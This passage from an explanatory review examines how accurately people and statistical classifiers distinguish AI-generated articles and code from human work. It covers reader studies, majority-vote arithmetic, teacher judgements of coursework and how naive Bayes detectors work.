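All nine readers judged the first batch, which paired the human articles with ones by GPT-4o, then a widely used OpenAI model. Four readers had little experience with language models or used them only for things other than writing. They caught 56.7% of the generated articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing, so long texts alone evidently don't make the task easy. The other five regularly used models for writing and editing, and they caught 92.7% and wrongly flagged 3.3%. (The paper also gives the 3.3% rate as 4.0%, and the less experienced group's rate as both 51.7% and 52.5%. Each discrepancy amounts to a single judgement, and the five readers' individual rates average 3.3%.) The less experienced group was almost as confident as the other, averaging 4.0 out of 5 compared with 4.4.

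Only the five experienced readers continued. The second batch used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the company Anthropic. For the third, GPT-4o wrote articles and then paraphrased them sentence by sentence. The fourth used o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model that none of the readers had seen before. For the fifth, the researchers paid the readers to list their clues, compiled the lists into a guidebook, and told o1-pro to write articles that would get past someone using it. The published error rates imply these accuracies:

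| | GPT-4o | Claude | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, disguised | All 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | 97% | 100% | 100% | 95% | 83% | 95% |
| Reader 2 | 98% | 75% | 88% | 90% | 88% | 88% |
| Reader 3 | 90% | 100% | 97% | 58% | 48% | 79% |
| Reader 4 | 92% | 92% | 95% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Reader 5 | 97% | 93% | 97% | 97% | 97% | 96% |
| Majority vote | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 99.7% |
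| Pangram (detector) | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 98% |
| GPTZero (detector) | 100% | 98% | 100% | 88% | 72% | 92% |

Reader 3 labelled all 60 articles in the Claude batch correctly, then identified only five of the 30 plain o1-pro articles (16.7%) and none of the disguised ones. This reader took contractions, slang and words like "just" and "actually" as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used them often. Two thirds of Reader 3's explanations for the plain o1-pro batch mentioned formality, but none did in the previous two batches.

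Reader 2 instead had trouble detecting Claude's articles. This reader relied heavily on words that models overuse, but had never worked with Claude and did not know which words it uses most. Unfamiliarity can't fully explain the difficulty, because three other readers had never used Claude either and each detected at least 29 of its 30 articles.

Pangram and GPTZero are commercial detectors, and the table shows the version of Pangram trained on disguised text. Three of the five readers beat GPTZero over all 300 articles, but none beat Pangram. Free detectors did worse. One of them, Binoculars, which measures how predictable a text is to language models, caught two of the 30 disguised articles at its more sensitive setting.

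It is harder to say whether the skill extends to fiction. In a pilot study with short stories from Reddit, one column of the results table appears to be mislabelled. It lists a false positive rate of 93.3% for Reader 1, which would mean that Reader 1 flagged almost every story. But the paper also says that the less experienced readers did better on stories than on articles, which only makes sense if the column shows the share of human stories that each person labelled correctly. If so, Reader 1 scored 95%. The test was easy in any case, since some of the human authors wrote "u" for "you" or typed in capitals.

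### What the experienced readers noticed

Russell and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the experienced readers' 1,500 written explanations by type of clue. Vocabulary came up in 53% of them, sentence structure in 36%, grammar and punctuation in 25%, originality in 24% and quotations in 22%. The readers knew words that models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament". They also noticed lists of exactly three things, cheerful closing summaries, and interviewees who all talked the same way. Human journalists repeated "says", while the models tended to use "notes" or "explains". Only Reader 1 noticed the models' choice of names, although 63% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude articles included a person named Emily or Sarah.

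The less experienced readers looked at some of the same features but drew the wrong conclusions. They treated any fancy word as a sign of AI, while the experienced readers looked for specific ones. They wrongly expected people to write more grammatically than models, as did the readers of online profiles in Jakesch and colleagues' experiments. They also attributed neutral prose to AI, so they mislabeled many human articles as AI.

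These explanations record what readers could put into words, and other impressions may have influenced their decisions. Adding the guidebook of clues to GPT-4o's instructions did not give it much of the readers' skill. When it labeled the articles, its true positive rate rose from 71% to 76%, but its false positive rate also rose, from 7% to 9%. A more useful test would be to give the four less experienced readers the guidebook and a new set of articles.

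The clues also led readers to wrongly flag some human articles. Readers cited vocabulary in 31% of their explanations for flagging these articles, typically because a journalist had used a word like "delve". Reader 1 flagged seven of the 30 human articles in the disguised batch, up from two in the batch before.

### A vote of five is not a reader

The near-perfect result that people usually quote from this study, one error in 300 articles, belongs to the majority vote. The average accuracy of the five readers was 91%. A majority errs only when at least three of the five make the same mistake on the same article. If each reader independently gives the right answer with probability p, the majority is right with probability

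10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

For p = 0.927, the average true positive rate on the first batch, this comes to about 99.7%. Five readers who are each right 59% of the time, like the untrained readers in *TURING*, would reach about 67% by voting. Five who guess would stay at 50%, and five who are each right 40% of the time would drop to 32%.

The formula assumes that readers make mistakes independently, but real readers often share misconceptions, and some texts are hard for everyone. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* cites a 2019 study of machine-written product reviews in which individual judges scored 66.6% and a majority vote of five scored 72.6%. With independent errors, the vote should have reached about 79%, so overlapping mistakes seem to have eliminated roughly half of the possible gain.

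The experienced freelancers did better in this respect. Given each person's error rates in each batch, a majority vote would get about 1.3 of the 300 articles wrong on average if their errors were independent. The actual vote got one wrong. A likely reason is that they looked for different things. For example, Reader 4 paid attention to how an article flowed and why someone might have written it, while Reader 5 checked whether the quotations sounded natural. A single wrong vote is too little evidence to rule out some overlap in their errors. The article the vote got wrong, an o1-pro piece about the search for a ninth planet, fooled the three readers who concentrated most on vocabulary and sentence structure. If all five had worked that way, the vote would probably have missed more.

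A vote also costs more than a single reader's judgement. Russell and colleagues paid about $2.82 per judgement including bonuses, or roughly $14 per article for five readers, and allowed a week for each batch. A teacher who marks essays alone can expect only the accuracy of a single reader, which might be similar to Reader 3's.

### An upper bound on human accuracy?

*Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* reports an average accuracy of 87.6% for 19 people across 16 datasets, nine languages and nine kinds of text. The researchers wanted to find the "upper bound" of human detection, so they left out ordinary readers. The 19 participants were six undergraduates who had already done research on detection, three master's students, six doctoral students and four postdocs. All of them worked on language technology and judged texts in their native language.

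Most of the annotators had an easier task than the freelancers. In 17 of the 21 rounds of judging, they picked the human text from a side-by-side pair. Their accuracy in those rounds averaged about 91%, which corresponds to roughly 82% on single texts under the usual signal detection assumptions. In the only two rounds that used single texts, accuracy was 80% on Russian academic summaries and 50.1% on Arabic tweets. The tweets covered four dialects, and a single annotator judged them. In ten of the 21 rounds, the annotators saw labelled examples before they started.

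The 87.6% also gives small rounds a lot of weight. If every item counts equally, the published scores average about 85%. Sixteen of the rounds had only one annotator, so a low score there could reflect a difficult dataset or an annotator who was bad at the task.

Some of the high scores may also be due to formatting rather than writing. The annotators named formatting as one of five main differences between the sources. The models used bullet points and Markdown, a simple notation for headings and bold type, while the human texts were often plain blocks. The researchers suggest that the human texts may have lost their formatting when they were collected and converted. If so, the difference is a dataset artefact, and a judge who relied on it would do much worse on texts with their original formatting.

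A result on Chinese student essays is harder to dismiss. Three annotators averaged 97%, with individual scores from 96% to 99%. They judged pairs in which one text, both or neither could be human, so they could not simply choose the more human-looking one.

The annotators then wrote new prompts to ask the models for concrete details, less formulaic structure and more variety. When the same people judged the new texts from 13 of the datasets, their average accuracy fell to 72.5%. They had more practice by then, so the decline probably understates the effect of the prompts.

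"Upper bound" is therefore the wrong term. The researchers argue that the general public would do worse than these annotators, which is plausible, but that would only make the annotators better than average. A score that somebody has achieved is a lower bound on what people can do. For instance, one undergraduate picked the human text 50.7% of the time on Vietnamese Wikipedia articles, which doesn't show that no Vietnamese speaker could do better. An upper bound would require an argument that covers every possible reader, including those not tested.

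### Experiments with feedback

The freelancers never learned which of their answers were right. Feedback might teach other people the same skill, but short training has helped little so far. The best training method that Clark and colleagues tried raised accuracy to only 55%, and feedback on individual profiles made no difference in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment.

A more recent attempt to train readers also failed. Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner (2026), in *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities*, asked 252 people in the UK to judge whether replies to health questions were written by a human or AI. The human replies came from verified medical professionals on Reddit and the AI replies from GPT-3.5. Everyone first judged three practice replies. About half of the participants also learned whether they had been right and saw notes on telltale signs, such as repetition and details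 copied from the question. Everyone then judged three new replies about either diabetes or back pain.

The training had no detectable effect, and neither did experience of the condition, whether the participant's own or that of someone they lived with. The topic mattered much more. Participants got 67% of the back pain replies right and 47% of the diabetes replies. Many thought the generated diabetes advice sounded warm and personal, and took this as a sign of a human author. However, there were only three questions for each condition, so the gap may reflect those particular replies more than the topic.

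Shulman and colleagues had around 380 judgements in each group, so they could easily have missed a training gain of five points. The practice items were also unrelated to back pain or diabetes. The experiment is decent evidence against a quick tutorial for forum moderators, but it provides little evidence about what someone could learn from a hundred examples.

*Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, the journal version of the 2025 study on readers' misplaced confidence, reports that readers who got immediate feedback became significantly more accurate and better at judging when they were likely to be right. At first, readers expected AI to write like an administrator or a scientist and people to write like novelists or speakers in a dialogue. They also expected the more readable text to be the human one. Feedback taught them how far to trust the first assumption and helped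 correct the second. The time participants had previously spent using AI had a negligible effect on their accuracy.

### Experience or selection?

That last finding doesn't fit well with the full title of Russell and colleagues' paper, which calls frequent users of ChatGPT for writing "accurate and robust detectors". The wording suggests that using ChatGPT for writing makes people good at detection, but the study could also have found a few people who were already good at it.

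The recruitment process strongly supports the second explanation. Reader 1 was the only one of the first five freelancers to do well. Russell and colleagues then tested ten more people with similar backgrounds, all of whom often used language models, had edited their output and had worked professionally as writers or editors. The candidates first judged five articles that most of the original group had got wrong, and five candidates labelled at least four correctly. Those five judged the rest of the first batch, and the four who got at least 54 of its 60 articles right joined the study, so six of the ten did not qualify despite having the relevant experience.

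The 92.7% on the first batch is partly due to the entry requirement, because readers who scored below 90% on those articles were excluded. The later batches are a fairer test, and the five readers averaged about 90% on them, so their first result was not just luck. But the researchers compared these readers, who had passed a difficult test, with four people who faced no such test. How well a typical frequent user would do remains unknown.

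Other studies also suggest that experience is not enough. According to *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, the six annotators in *M4* were all researchers who often used language models, yet their accuracy on answers from Reddit ranged from 41% to 94%. The same paper describes an experiment by Chein and colleagues in which people with better abstract reasoning were better detectors, while smartphone and social media use made no significant difference. In *TURING*, Kalashnikova and colleagues found that annotators' personal characteristics, though not their age, affected accuracy.

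Experience must still explain part of the result, because readers had to learn the most frequent clues, such as GPT-4o's tendency to name its experts Emily. Skill with language does not seem to be enough, since three of the four less experienced readers were also writers, editors or tutors. The fourth used language models every day but worked in finance and operations. An earlier comparison by Guo and colleagues, which *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* also cites, points the same way. Frequent users of language models averaged over 90%, while people with little or no experience scored 48% in English and 54% in Chinese.

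Neither familiarity with the topic nor years of teaching significantly affected accuracy in *Detecting Artificial Intelligence–Generated Versus Human-Written Medical Student Essays*. The 35 experts in medicine or the humanities each judged two pairs of texts and were right 70% of the time, equivalent to about 64% on single texts. However, their 69 decisions are too few to detect a modest effect.

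Most plausibly, some people learn to recognize a model's writing habits by working closely with its prose, though some learn much more than others. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to edit model output for a few months, then giving everyone, including those who learned nothing, articles from a model they had never seen.

### What a human baseline has to specify

Until someone runs that experiment, "human accuracy" on a detection task has no single value. For Russell and colleagues' articles, it could mean 52% (the less experienced readers on the first batch), 91% (the average experienced reader) or 99.7% (the vote). A classifier with 95% accuracy would exceed the first two figures but not the third.

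For a baseline to be useful, researchers therefore have to report the number of readers, their qualifications, how many candidates were rejected, and whether the qualifying items also counted towards the final score. They should also report whether the readers had seen labelled examples or received feedback, whether the readers judged single texts or pairs, and whether the score belongs to one reader or a panel. Individual results are worth publishing too, because the average of 88% on the plain o1-pro articles hides the difference between four people who scored at least 90% and one who scored 58%.

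Researchers also need to name the model and the prompt when they report the baseline, which can go out of date quickly. Reader 3, for example, would have been an excellent choice for any study that ended before o1-pro.

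## Programmers and teachers judging code

Far fewer researchers have tested how well people recognise model-written code than model-written text. The main experiments used code by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI models from 2022 and 2023, so the results are now mostly of historical interest. Programmers judging isolated pieces of code did no better than guessing, but teachers judging coursework were about 70% to 85% accurate.

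### Isolated pieces of code

In *ChatGPT Code Detection*, Oedingen, Engelhardt and colleagues (2024) asked 20 people to judge 20 pieces of Python code each. The code solved competition-style programming problems. GPT-3.5 wrote half of it, and people had written the other half before ChatGPT's release. Half of the judges held a master's degree and another 40% a doctorate, and they had used Python for five years on average. Nobody told them that the two sources were equally common. Their average accuracy was 48.7%, with a standard deviation of 14.7 percentage points between judges.

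The uncertainty of that average follows from the spread and the number of judges:

standard error = 14.7 / √20 ≈ 3.3 points

95% interval = 48.7 ± 2.09 × 3.3 ≈ 42% to 56%

The multiplier is 2.09 instead of the usual 1.96 because the spread is estimated from only 20 people. The interval includes 50% but excludes the 59% that untrained readers of text reached in *TURING*. It accounts only for variation between people, so the average for other code could lie outside it.

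The judges' scores also had a standard deviation of 14.7 points, which is more than guessing would usually produce. Someone who guesses on 20 items has an expected accuracy of 50% with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20), or 11.2 points. If all 20 judges had been guessing, a spread of 14.7 points or more would have occurred only about once in 40 experiments. A habit of favouring one answer can't explain the extra variation, because a judge who ignores the code and answers "ChatGPT" 80% of the time still averages 50% on a balanced set, with less variation than a judge who flips a coin.

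More likely, some judges noticed a real difference and interpreted it correctly, while others interpreted it backwards. Removing the variation expected from guessing leaves √(14.7² − 11.2²), or about 9.5 points, for real differences between people. Some judges would then have a long-run accuracy near 60% and others near 40%. This is a rough estimate from a small group, and confirming it would require retesting the same people on new code.

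Xu, Ni and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing LLM-generated from Human-written Code by Contrastive Learning*, collected functions (short, named blocks of code that each do one job) from real software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. They gave GPT-3.5 the description of each function and had it write its own version. In April 2023, 21 Python developers and 23 Java developers, all with three to five years of programming experience, each judged ten human-written and ten GPT-3.5 functions. The Python group scored 50% and the Java group 49.75%.

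One pair from the collection shows how few clues there can be. Both functions rotate a point around the origin, and the lines that do the rotation are almost identical. The human function is named "rotate" and converts degrees to radians with a written-out formula. ChatGPT's is named "rotate_coordinate", uses a library function for the conversion, and declares the type of every input.

The developers called 58.86% of the ChatGPT functions human, so their true positive rate was 41.14%. Their false positive rate was 41.59%. The formulas for sensitivity and bias give:

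d′ = z(0.4114) − z(0.4159) = −0.224 + 0.212 ≈ −0.01

c = −½ × (−0.224 − 0.212) ≈ +0.22

The developers' sensitivity was practically zero. They answered "human" about 59% of the time, but this bias did not cause their low score. The judges in the other experiment had no such bias. They attributed 48% of the ChatGPT code and about 51% of the human code to ChatGPT.

The two groups of developers made 880 judgements in total. If these were independent, the 95% interval for d′ would be about −0.18 to +0.16, and the upper end corresponds to an accuracy of only 53%. But each language had just 20 functions, and the published averages could hide the same mixture of good judges and judges who got the labels backwards.

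### Teachers judging coursework

Wang, Akins and colleagues (2023), in *Student Mastery or AI Deception?*, tested ten instructors and teaching assistants at the University of British Columbia. Each judged 32 solutions to four assignments from the first two programming courses. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) wrote 14 of the solutions, and past students of the courses wrote the other 18. The teachers caught 69% of the ChatGPT solutions and wrongly flagged 22% of the students' solutions.

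Wang and colleagues call the 69% an "accuracy rate", but it matches the teachers' average recall, which is another name for the true positive rate. Their overall accuracy was higher:

(14 × 0.693 + 18 × 0.78) / 32 ≈ 74%

The teachers' error rates correspond to a d′ of about 1.3, far above the programmers' zero, but their judgments would still be a poor basis for accusations. In a class where ChatGPT wrote ten of 100 submissions, teachers with these error rates would catch seven of the ten and wrongly flag about 20 of the other 90.

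The teachers also differed greatly from one another. Wang and colleagues measured individual performance with the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged solutions that really are ChatGPT's:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The teachers' F1 scores ranged from 40% to 100%. F1 has no fixed chance level, but on these 32 solutions, flipping a coin would score around 47% and always answering "ChatGPT" would score 61%. The lowest score is therefore consistent with guessing, and the teacher with the highest score got all 32 answers right. More experienced teachers did better. Seven of the ten teachers described the task as very time-consuming.

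Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Generating Code*, ran a smaller test with homework from Harvard's introductory course on data visualisation. Three former teaching fellows, also co-authors of the paper, graded work by students, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without knowing the source. They then rated each submission on a five-point scale from "definitely human" to "definitely AI". Of their 54 ratings, 38 were right, eight wrong and eight unsure. Their accuracy was 70% if unsure ratings count as wrong, or 83% if they are excluded.

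All eight mistakes were "maybe human" ratings of work by GPT, so the fellows never mistook a student's work for a model's. They used that rating 12 times and were right four times, but every other rating in which they took a side was correct. Their confidence was therefore a good guide to their accuracy, which is not true of most untrained readers of text.

The score that guessing would have produced is less clear, because Chen and colleagues don't state how many of the 54 ratings were of GPT's work. Two fellows graded each submission, so the total would fit three submissions for each of the nine assignments, one from each model and one from a student. In that case, a grader who always answered "AI" would have been right 67% of the time.

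A third group of teachers judged the output of code rather than the code itself. Yeadon, Testrow and Peach (2024), in *A comparison of Human, GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 Performance*, had three markers assess 100 reports, each containing 14 plots, from a physics coding course at Durham University. Students produced half of the reports, and the other half came from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, including ten that mixed GPT-4's plots with students' plots and were counted as AI. The markers were 89%, 77% and 90% accurate.

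That success was partly due to how badly GPT-3.5 did the task. Its reports earned average marks of 31%, or 49% with specially adapted prompts, while students averaged about 92%. The markers also rated reports from 0 ("definitely AI") to 3 ("definitely human"). GPT-3.5's reports without the adapted prompts averaged 0.03, GPT-4's reports with them averaged 1.17, and the students' reports averaged 2.37.

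Some of the rates in this table follow from the published figures by arithmetic.

| Study | Judges | Material | True positive rate | False positive rate | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oedingen and colleagues | 20 people, mostly with graduate degrees | Solutions to competition-style problems | 48% | 51% | 49% | −0.1 |
| Xu and colleagues | 44 developers | Single functions without comments | 41% | 42% | 50% | 0.0 |
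| Wang and colleagues | 10 instructors and assistants | Solutions to programming assignments | 69% | 22% | 74% | 1.3 |
| Chen and colleagues | 3 teaching fellows | Data visualisation homework | Unknown | 0%, without "unsure" | 70%, or 83% without "unsure" | Unknown |
| Yeadon and colleagues | 3 markers | Reports of 14 plots | 83% | 13% | 85% | 2.1 |

### Why the teachers did better

Chen and colleagues' graders beat chance, although readers of GPT's prose had not. The paper suggests that professionals might judge better than lay people, or that code might be easier to judge than ordinary language. But the developers in Xu and colleagues' experiment were professionals judging code, and they scored 50%, so neither suggestion is enough to explain the graders' success. The teachers had more specific advantages.

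The teachers knew the assignments and what the class had covered, while a developer looking at a function from GitHub has no syllabus to compare it with. A beginner's program that uses a technique from a later week looks suspicious to a teacher, and the teachers in British Columbia named untaught methods as one of their cues. *To Police or to Guide* (2026), a study of computer science instructors' policies on AI, found that instructors still considered this cue reliable.

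The human code was also easier to recognise in the courses. Its writers were beginners, while ChatGPT's solutions were close to perfect, earning full marks on 16 of the 18 assignments in the two courses. A coding error or a misspelled message therefore suggested that a student had written the code. The functions from GitHub came from developers whose work looks more like ChatGPT's. Oedingen and colleagues tested every solution and discarded those that failed, which removed 72% of the GPT code and 29% of the human code. This filtering made the two classes more comparable, but judges could no longer use wrong answers as evidence.

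Most of the teachers also had more material to judge. The functions in Xu and colleagues' collection averaged eight to 15 lines. The Harvard homework could include several files of code, a working visualisation and written answers, any of which could contain a clue. The teachers in British Columbia saw shorter programs but could compare about eight solutions to each assignment, three or four of them by ChatGPT. In a separate test of plagiarism software, Wang and colleagues found that ChatGPT's answers to one question start to resemble each other once there are enough of them. A teacher may have noticed the same resemblance.

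The teachers had all of these advantages at once, so the experiments can't show how much each contributed. Researchers could separate their effects by giving the same 32 solutions, in random order, to programmers who know nothing about the courses. If the programmers also scored about 74%, the coursework was easier to judge. If they scored 50%, the teachers' knowledge of the courses explained their higher score.

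### The cues people used

The developers in Xu and colleagues' study gave 31 explanations, which mentioned coding style 18 times, the logic of the code 15 times and intuition five times. They said that ChatGPT chose long variable names, kept strictly to naming conventions and wrote functions that did simpler things. They were largely right. In a sample the researchers examined by hand, ChatGPT gave variables meaningful names in about 98% of cases, while people often used abbreviations such as "o" for "object". Across all of the roughly 510,000 pairs, ChatGPT's Python functions averaged 8 lines, compared with 14 for the human ones. ChatGPT's function names averaged 17.6 characters, compared with 13.6 for the human ones.

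People could name valid cues and still score 50%, partly because a difference between averages can be of little help in judging a single function. Plenty of human functions are short and have long names. People may also have applied their rules inconsistently, or thought of them only when asked for reasons in the questionnaire.

The researchers had also deleted all comments (notes that the computer ignores), which removed some of the best evidence. About 14% of the ChatGPT functions in the sample were unfinished skeletons, with comments telling the user to fill in the rest. About 95% of ChatGPT's function names reused words from the description it had received, a description that the judges probably could not see. Even without comments, a classifier trained on the collection was right over 96% of the time, so the remaining code still contained usable differences.

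The teachers in British Columbia looked for mistakes, inconsistent spacing and methods students hadn't been taught. They also used some weaker cues. One was failing to close a Scanner, the Java tool that reads what a user types. Wang and colleagues don't say whether the teachers associated this mistake with students or ChatGPT, but a ChatGPT solution printed in the paper also contains it. Another was placeholder code that Eclipse, a program for writing Java, inserts automatically. This code shows that someone used Eclipse, but a student could paste ChatGPT's code into the same file. Wang and colleagues also note that small changes in formatting would defeat many of these cues.

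The Harvard fellows correctly expected GPT's designs to be generic, its use of programming libraries to be odd, and its descriptions of charts to be wrong. These versions of GPT could not see images, so they sometimes described bar charts that did not exist. But the fellows also wrongly believed that GPT does not write informally, which led to several of the mistaken "maybe human" ratings. One fellow thought that some comments in the code were "informal enough that they seem student written". Reader 3 in Russell and colleagues' experiment made the same mistake with articles by o1-pro.

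The Durham markers noticed that GPT's plots often had misplaced labels or strange font sizes and kept the software's default colours, while students made bolder and sometimes garish choices. Even GPT-4 with adapted prompts earned lower marks than the students, so poor work in this course suggested a model, whereas errors in the British Columbia course suggested a student. A teacher who applied a rule about errors from one course to the other would have misjudged many answers, even though both courses used GPT models from about the same time.

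### Code by newer models

No published study appears to have measured how accurately people recognise code by the models of 2025 and 2026. The closest is *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Four maintainers, who decide which changes enter an open-source project, reviewed 296 changes by models released in 2024 and 2025 and 47 by people, without knowing the source of any change. METR asked them whether they would accept each change, not who had written it. METR noted that they could have guessed the source from typical mistakes and styles.

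The maintainers accepted 68% of the human changes, but only between a third and a half of the model-written changes that had passed automated tests. Labelling every rejected change "model" and every accepted one "human" would therefore be right between 59% and 67% of the time in a test with equal numbers of each. This doesn't measure how well the maintainers could detect AI, because the human changes had already been reviewed and merged, which gave them an advantage in quality, and some maintainers may have recognised them. It does suggest that experts could still see differences between the two groups in late 2025.

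Other recent experiments test how people react to authorship labels. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked reviewers' eye movements as they read code that was all human-written and dated from before October 2021, though some of it was labelled as the work of a fictional AI tool. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners, and 64.9% reported lower initial trust in AI-written changes than in human ones. Such work can show how beliefs about authorship affect people, but not how often those beliefs are correct.

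Tests of automatic detectors can lag behind the models too. *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life* (2026) used human-written and model-written solutions to 18 programming problems. The model-written solutions came from systems from around 2023, such as StarCoder, Code Llama and Bing AI Chat.

People might now do better or worse than in the early experiments. Some of the old cues were mistakes, such as GPT's imaginary bar charts, that better models are less likely to make. Other differences lasted longer. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025), a large comparison of code quality, found that model-written code was simpler and more repetitive and often contained unused parts. An instructor in *Editrail* (2026), a study of how students use AI for programming, described AI code as "often too beautiful and concise" for a student. Programmers have also seen far more model-written code than the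 judges of 2023 had. So neither the old scores of 50% nor the teachers' 74% is evidence of how well people can recognise today's code.

Code has become harder to label as either "human" or "AI" because one submission can contain both. In the visualisation course described in *Code Is Cheap. Show Me the Talk* (2026), 25 of 38 submissions for the first assignment reported some use of AI, although extra credit for disclosure may have raised that number. Teams most often used AI to write code, find errors and adjust the design. A grader asked to put such a submission into one of two classes, as the Harvard fellows were in 2023, could correctly identify who wrote every line and still be marked wrong. The staff of the newer course instead asked students to explain their code aloud, which tests whether they understand it but doesn't establish who wrote it.

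Reviewers in software projects rarely judge code alone either. Rahman and colleagues describe them inferring authorship from the description of a change, its tests, its history and the contributor's behaviour. A useful new experiment would give judges all of this material and ask how much of the change a model wrote. METR's maintainers already had most of the code needed for a first attempt, and adding that question to each review would have produced a human baseline for models from 2024 and 2025.

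## Why token statistics reveal more than reading does

The programmers Oedingen and colleagues tested did no better than guessing, but a simple program labelled the same kind of code correctly about 88% of the time. The program only checks which tokens appear and whether each is more common in ChatGPT's code or in people's, and it can't tell what the code does. In code, a token can be a keyword, part of a variable name, a bracket or a run of spaces.

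### A classifier built from token counts

The program is a naive Bayes classifier. Oedingen and colleagues trained it on solutions to 80% of their programming problems, tested it on solutions to the other 20%, and repeated this with ten different splits. Keeping the problems separate was important because most of their models scored about four points higher when solutions to the same problem could appear in both sets.

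During training, the program estimates how common each token is in human code and in ChatGPT code. It drops any token that occurs fewer than 32 times in either class, because estimates from so few occurrences are unreliable. About 1,366 tokens remained. The researchers chose 32 because it worked best among the values they tried, which may have raised the reported accuracy slightly.

To classify a new piece of code, the program looks up which of the 1,366 tokens it contains, about 144 on average. It then calculates a score for each class:

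score(ChatGPT) = P(ChatGPT) × P(token 1 | ChatGPT) × … × P(token 144 | ChatGPT)

score(human) = P(human) × P(token 1 | human) × … × P(token 144 | human)

The first factor is the share of code that comes from that source, and the vertical bar means "given". Dividing each score by the sum of the two gives the posterior probability of each source, which is its probability given the tokens. The program picks the source with the higher posterior probability. The method is called "naive" because multiplying the probabilities is only correct if the tokens occur independently within code from each source. This version also ignores the order of the tokens, how often each one repeats, and which ones are missing.

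The program's accuracy was 87.8%. Oedingen and colleagues then ran all the code through Black, which gives Python code a uniform layout, and the accuracy was still 86.1%, so most of the evidence was not in the spacing. But the formatting did change the program's mix of errors. The published figures imply that it caught 95% of the ChatGPT code and wrongly flagged 19% of the human code before formatting, compared with 86% and 14% afterwards. Its d′ fell only from 2.5 to 2.2, but it no longer leaned towards answering "ChatGPT".

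### Adding up weak cues

Dividing one score by the other shows how the evidence accumulates. Each token contributes a likelihood ratio, its probability in ChatGPT code divided by its probability in human code:

posterior odds = prior odds × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × … × ratio 144

A reader learns almost nothing from one token with a ratio of 1.03. If the two sources are equally likely beforehand, it raises the probability that ChatGPT wrote the text from 50% to 50.7%. But the ratios of 144 independent tokens like this multiply to 1.03¹⁴⁴, or about 70, which raises the probability to 98.6%.

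In practice, some tokens point to ChatGPT and others to a human, so they partly cancel out. If 82 tokens point to ChatGPT and 62 point equally strongly to a human, only the surplus of 20 counts. The combined ratio is then about 1.8, and the probability that ChatGPT wrote the text is 64%. With 144 independent cues this weak, a classifier would be right only about 57% of the time, because the cues would almost never all point to the same source. To reach 88%, each cue would need a ratio of about 1.2, which means it would point to the correct source 55% of the time.

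A cue that is right 55% of the time is too weak for anyone to notice while reading. To match the program, a programmer would have to know how common more than a thousand tokens are in each source and multiply 144 ratios in their head. Oedingen and colleagues leave open whether people could learn an equivalent skill from labelled examples. The experienced readers in Russell and colleagues' experiment succeeded with far fewer but much stronger cues, such as words that models greatly overuse.

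### When tokens depend on each other

Real tokens are not independent. *Naive Bayes and Text Classification I* (2014) gives the example of "peanut", which makes "butter" more likely to appear in the same document. In Python, "for" is usually followed by "in". A naive Bayes classifier counts both tokens as separate evidence even if the second adds no information.

Suppose the 144 tokens with a ratio of 1.03 were really 72 pairs whose tokens always appeared together. The correct combined ratio would be 1.03⁷², or about 8.4, which gives an 89% probability of ChatGPT. The classifier would still report 98.6%, which leads to the same answer but is far too high.

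This is one reason why naive Bayes often classifies well despite its false assumption. *A Comparison of Techniques for Sentiment Classification of Film Reviews* (2019) quotes Irina Rish, who made the same point in 2001, that the decisions can be right even when the probabilities are inaccurate. The method also doesn't need full independence. *Machine Learning in Automated Text Categorization* explains that it is enough if the dependence between tokens changes their joint probability by the same factor in both classes, because the factor then cancels out of the ratio.

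If some cues are repeated more than others, though, the classifier's answer can change. For example, three tokens might always appear together, each with a ratio of 1.5, while an independent fourth token has a ratio of 0.5. The correct combined ratio is 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, which favours a human author. The classifier counts the first cue three times, gets 1.5³ × 0.5 ≈ 1.7, and labels the text "ChatGPT".

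### Naive Bayes is not the Bayes-optimal classifier

Oedingen and colleagues call their program a "Bayes classifier", which is easily confused with the Bayes-optimal classifier, the hypothetical best possible detector that knows both sources' exact probabilities. Both apply Bayes' theorem, but the program is a naive Bayes classifier, which estimates its probabilities from a sample, discards much of the information in the code, and treats the remaining tokens as independent. Its score of 87.8% is therefore not an upper limit for other classifiers.

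Naive Bayes was not optimal on this data. It scored 87.8%, while a boosted-tree model, which combines many small decision trees that each correct the errors of earlier ones, reached 98.3%. Luck can't explain the difference, because the boosted trees' score had a standard deviation of only 0.09 points across the ten splits. Naive Bayes can be optimal in special cases, even with strongly dependent features, as Pedro Domingos and Michael Pazzani showed in work cited by *Thumbs up?*.

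The boosted trees had more information because they used token frequencies instead of just the presence or absence of each token. They could also learn from combinations of tokens, but that seems to have mattered little, since logistic regression, which only adds up weighted cues, reached 97.1% with the same frequencies. Logistic regression fits all the weights together, so it can split the weight between two tokens that always appear together instead of counting the same evidence twice.

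The boosted trees' probabilities were also well calibrated. When they gave pieces of code a certain probability of being ChatGPT's, about that share of them was. A better classifier might score higher than their 98.3%.

### How sampling leaves traces

ChatGPT learned from human code and text, but its choice of tokens still differs from that of humans, partly because of how language models produce text. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a separate rule, the decoding method, picks one. The simplest rule draws a token at random according to these probabilities. Tens of thousands of tokens may each be unlikely, but their combined probability can be substantial. If it is 4% at every step, a passage of 192 tokens will contain seven or eight of these unlikely tokens on average, and some will make no sense in context.

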